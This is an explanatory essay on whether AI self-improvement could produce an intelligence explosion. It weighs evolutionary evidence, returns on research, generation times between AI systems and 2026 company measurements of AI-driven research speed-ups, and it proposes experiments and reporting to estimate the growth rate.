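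In 2010, Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological growth and found a notable lack of models of an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Sandberg suggested that building one would require knowing what superhuman minds are like in general, or at least having some limit on how capable they could become and how fast. Yudkowsky looked for such limits in the history of human brains.

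Yudkowsky wanted to test the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out because each equal gain in intelligence takes far more work than the last. Evolution needed roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*. If each step took ten times as much work as the one before, a comparable step to modern humans should have taken 32 million years, but it took about 1.8 million. The comparison assumes the two steps are roughly equal, which Yudkowsky defends by pointing to the record of tools, campfires and brain sizes.

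Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if better neural designs had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, natural selection would have favoured smaller brains. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Yudkowsky infers that better designs made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. He also infers that gains in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

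One objection is that natural selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once our ancestors competed mainly with their brains. Evolution could then have done more design work in those 1.8 million years than in earlier periods of the same length. Yudkowsky answers that a mutation raising fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, while one raising it by 0.03% has only about a 0.06% chance. If further improvements to the brain had brought almost no benefit, the brain would hardly have kept evolving. He accepts that competition for mates might have rewarded small gains in intelligence out of proportion to their practical value.

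The evolutionary evidence counts against the idea that intelligence always needs exponentially more effort or hardware. It is much too rough to determine whether p is 0.9 or 1.1 for AI research. Early humans also did not design their own brains, so their history contains no example of the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky argues that if steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains, a mind that could direct its own improvement should accelerate. This holds only if AI designers can still make such gains with similar effort. He thinks they should be able to, because engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan several steps ahead.

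Yudkowsky found different growth curves in other cases. Multiplying a chess program's computing power by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of moves to how far it looks ahead. Chipmakers' research spending grew exponentially, and chip speeds grew exponentially at a faster rate. The number of scientific papers also grows exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that forecasters should look for one causal model that fits all these cases instead of choosing a favourite curve. He expects that even a good model could mostly be used to answer only rough yes-or-no questions. He thinks an intelligence explosion will happen, but he doesn't think anyone could use a model to predict the decade.

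### Will the growth last?

Thorstad, who questions predictions of catastrophe from power-seeking, also thinks people need much stronger evidence before assuming that self-improvement will stay fast for long. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a slow part of the research can hold up the rest, and that physical limits eventually stop growth.

Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth model lets us work out what this implies for AI. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those decades, so they rose by a factor of about two million. If λ is 1, an 18-fold rise in researchers was just enough to offset the growing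 difficulty, which makes β about

log(18)/log(2,000,000) ≈ 0.2

That would give p = 1.8, far above the value needed for an explosion, even though improving chips kept getting harder. Chips became two million times denser, but the number of people designing them rose only 18-fold. If every doubling in chip performance had doubled the number of researchers, their number would have grown far faster than the difficulty did. So the growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

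Thorstad's point about slow parts of research is a stronger objection to this calculation. Twice as many AI researchers get less than twice as much done if they have to share the same laboratories and computing power for experiments. Waiting for results also limits how much the work can speed up, however much thinking the machines do. Once AI research reached such a limit, its growth rate would stop rising, so growth would be at most exponential.

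He also argues that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years is improving linearly in points but exponentially in its odds of winning. Similarly, if A has a p of 1, its logarithm has a p of 0. Ord shows that changing the scale in this way can't create or remove a singularity, which in mathematics means growth to infinity in finite time. The most useful scale for predicting the loop is how much a system speeds up AI research, which points in a game don't measure.

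### The time round the loop

Fermi's reactor doubled its output every two minutes. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so a doubling took about 1,156 generations. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, which made the average generation much longer. If the neutrons that came out at once had been enough for the same growth per generation, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

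AI improvement has a generation time too, because people or machines have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that models of self-improvement have neglected this delay. The equation for dA/dt treats each improvement as if it speeds up research immediately. When p is 2 and k is 1, ability then becomes infinite after one year. But suppose the improvement arrives only at the end of each year, and each new system adds A² to the old ability. Starting from 1, ability after each of the first five years is

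2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

This growth is faster than exponential, but ability is still finite after any number of years. Larger gains in each generation can't change that, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite time.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times must shrink quickly enough for their total to be finite. They do in Yudkowsky's calculation, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With such generation times, ability can become infinite even if each generation adds the same fixed amount. But if generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much each generation adds.

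Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process might take decades. Rewriting the surrounding software leaves the model itself unchanged, so the gains would probably run out soon. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) similarly expect improvements to AI software to have the shortest delays and improvements to chip production the longest, because chipmakers have to build new factories.

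Suppose each generation doubles ability. The first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long, until the generation time reaches a minimum of one month. Ability would be infinite after 24 months without the minimum, but with it, ability is only 32 times its starting level by then. It then doubles every month, so it grows 4,096-fold over the next year. Ord expects growth of roughly this shape, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a very fast exponential and eventually levels off.

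Even with no delay, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ability then grows as the exponential of an exponential. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil had already thought this form more plausible than growth to infinity, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

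Self-improvement could still be too fast to manage. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a company would make a decade of progress every year.

### What the measurements of 2026 measure

By late 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed an estimated 46% of them without human help, up from 23% in March.

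If the successful tasks took no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, a project made up of such tasks would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). The figure for March is 1.3. Real gains would be smaller if people had to check the agents' work. Success also varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). A project that depends on such code can't go much faster than people can write it.

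These figures measure how much of the work AI can do. To estimate p, OpenAI would also need to know how much faster research goes as its agents improve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, published in September, points out that OpenAI had not shown that running agents for 3.1 times as long produces 3.1 times as much scientific output. Researchers were running a record number of experiments, but OpenAI had also given them much more computing power, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

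Google DeepMind's figures come closer to measuring growth itself. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing and organisational investment.

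A steady rise could mean that AI had contributed little so far, in which case the record contains almost no information about p. It could also mean that AI had contributed a lot, but that the research had become harder at about the same rate. λ and β would then be roughly equal, and p would be near 1. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra chips and staff.

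In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This is an executive's judgement rather than a measurement of growth, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn, or it may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

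*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) isolates one part of research, the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

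The result matters for Thorstad's argument about slow parts of research. If a shortage of computing for experiments holds a company back, choosing better experiments could relieve it. But *TasteVal* measures how good models are at a research skill, not how much that skill speeds up the development of their successors. A doubling every three months would also be possible if people had made all the improvements to the models. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence about the loop, but a single speed-up can't show how the next gain in ability will affect the pace.

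### Measuring the loop before it runs away

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improvement, recommends measuring how much each generation gains, how long it takes, what resources it uses and whether the gains carry over to other fields. Companies could collect these figures for every major model, but without controlled comparisons they would have trouble telling whether a generation took less time because of better AI or a larger budget.

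An experiment could separate the quantities in the formula for p. Researchers would give two AI systems the same training method to improve, the same chips and the same six months. One system would be twice as efficient as the other, so the chips could run twice as many copies of it. Suppose it achieves 1.5 times the improvement. The researchers would then ask the less efficient system to improve a newer training method that is already twice as efficient. Suppose it now achieves only 0.8 times its earlier improvement, because the easier ideas are gone. Each doubling of efficiency would then change the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and

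p = 1 + log2(1.2) ≈ 1.26

If each of the two measurements could be wrong by 15% in either direction, p could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. When k is 1, growth would gradually slow at the low value, and ability would become infinite in a year and a half at the high value. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment many times. They could start now with small models, which take hours to train instead of months, and check whether p stays about the same as the models get larger.

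Waiting to see the growth curve is less useful when growth is fast. Suppose forecasters want to watch ability double four times before they trust an estimate of p. With k = 1 and p = 1.1, that would take about two and a half years, leaving more than seven years before ability reaches infinity in the model. If p were 1.5 instead, it would take 18 months and leave six months.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to the range of ability already measured. According to Ord, we can't tell from any finite stretch of growth whether there will be a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. Returns could rise or fall just beyond the last measurement. An estimate of p above 1 is therefore evidence that growth will accelerate over the next few doublings, but weaker evidence about later growth.

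The minimum generation time may be easier to estimate early, because developers know how long they need to train and test a model. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If each generation took at least a month and at most doubled ability, ability could grow at most 4,096-fold in a year. If each took at least three months, the limit would be 16-fold.
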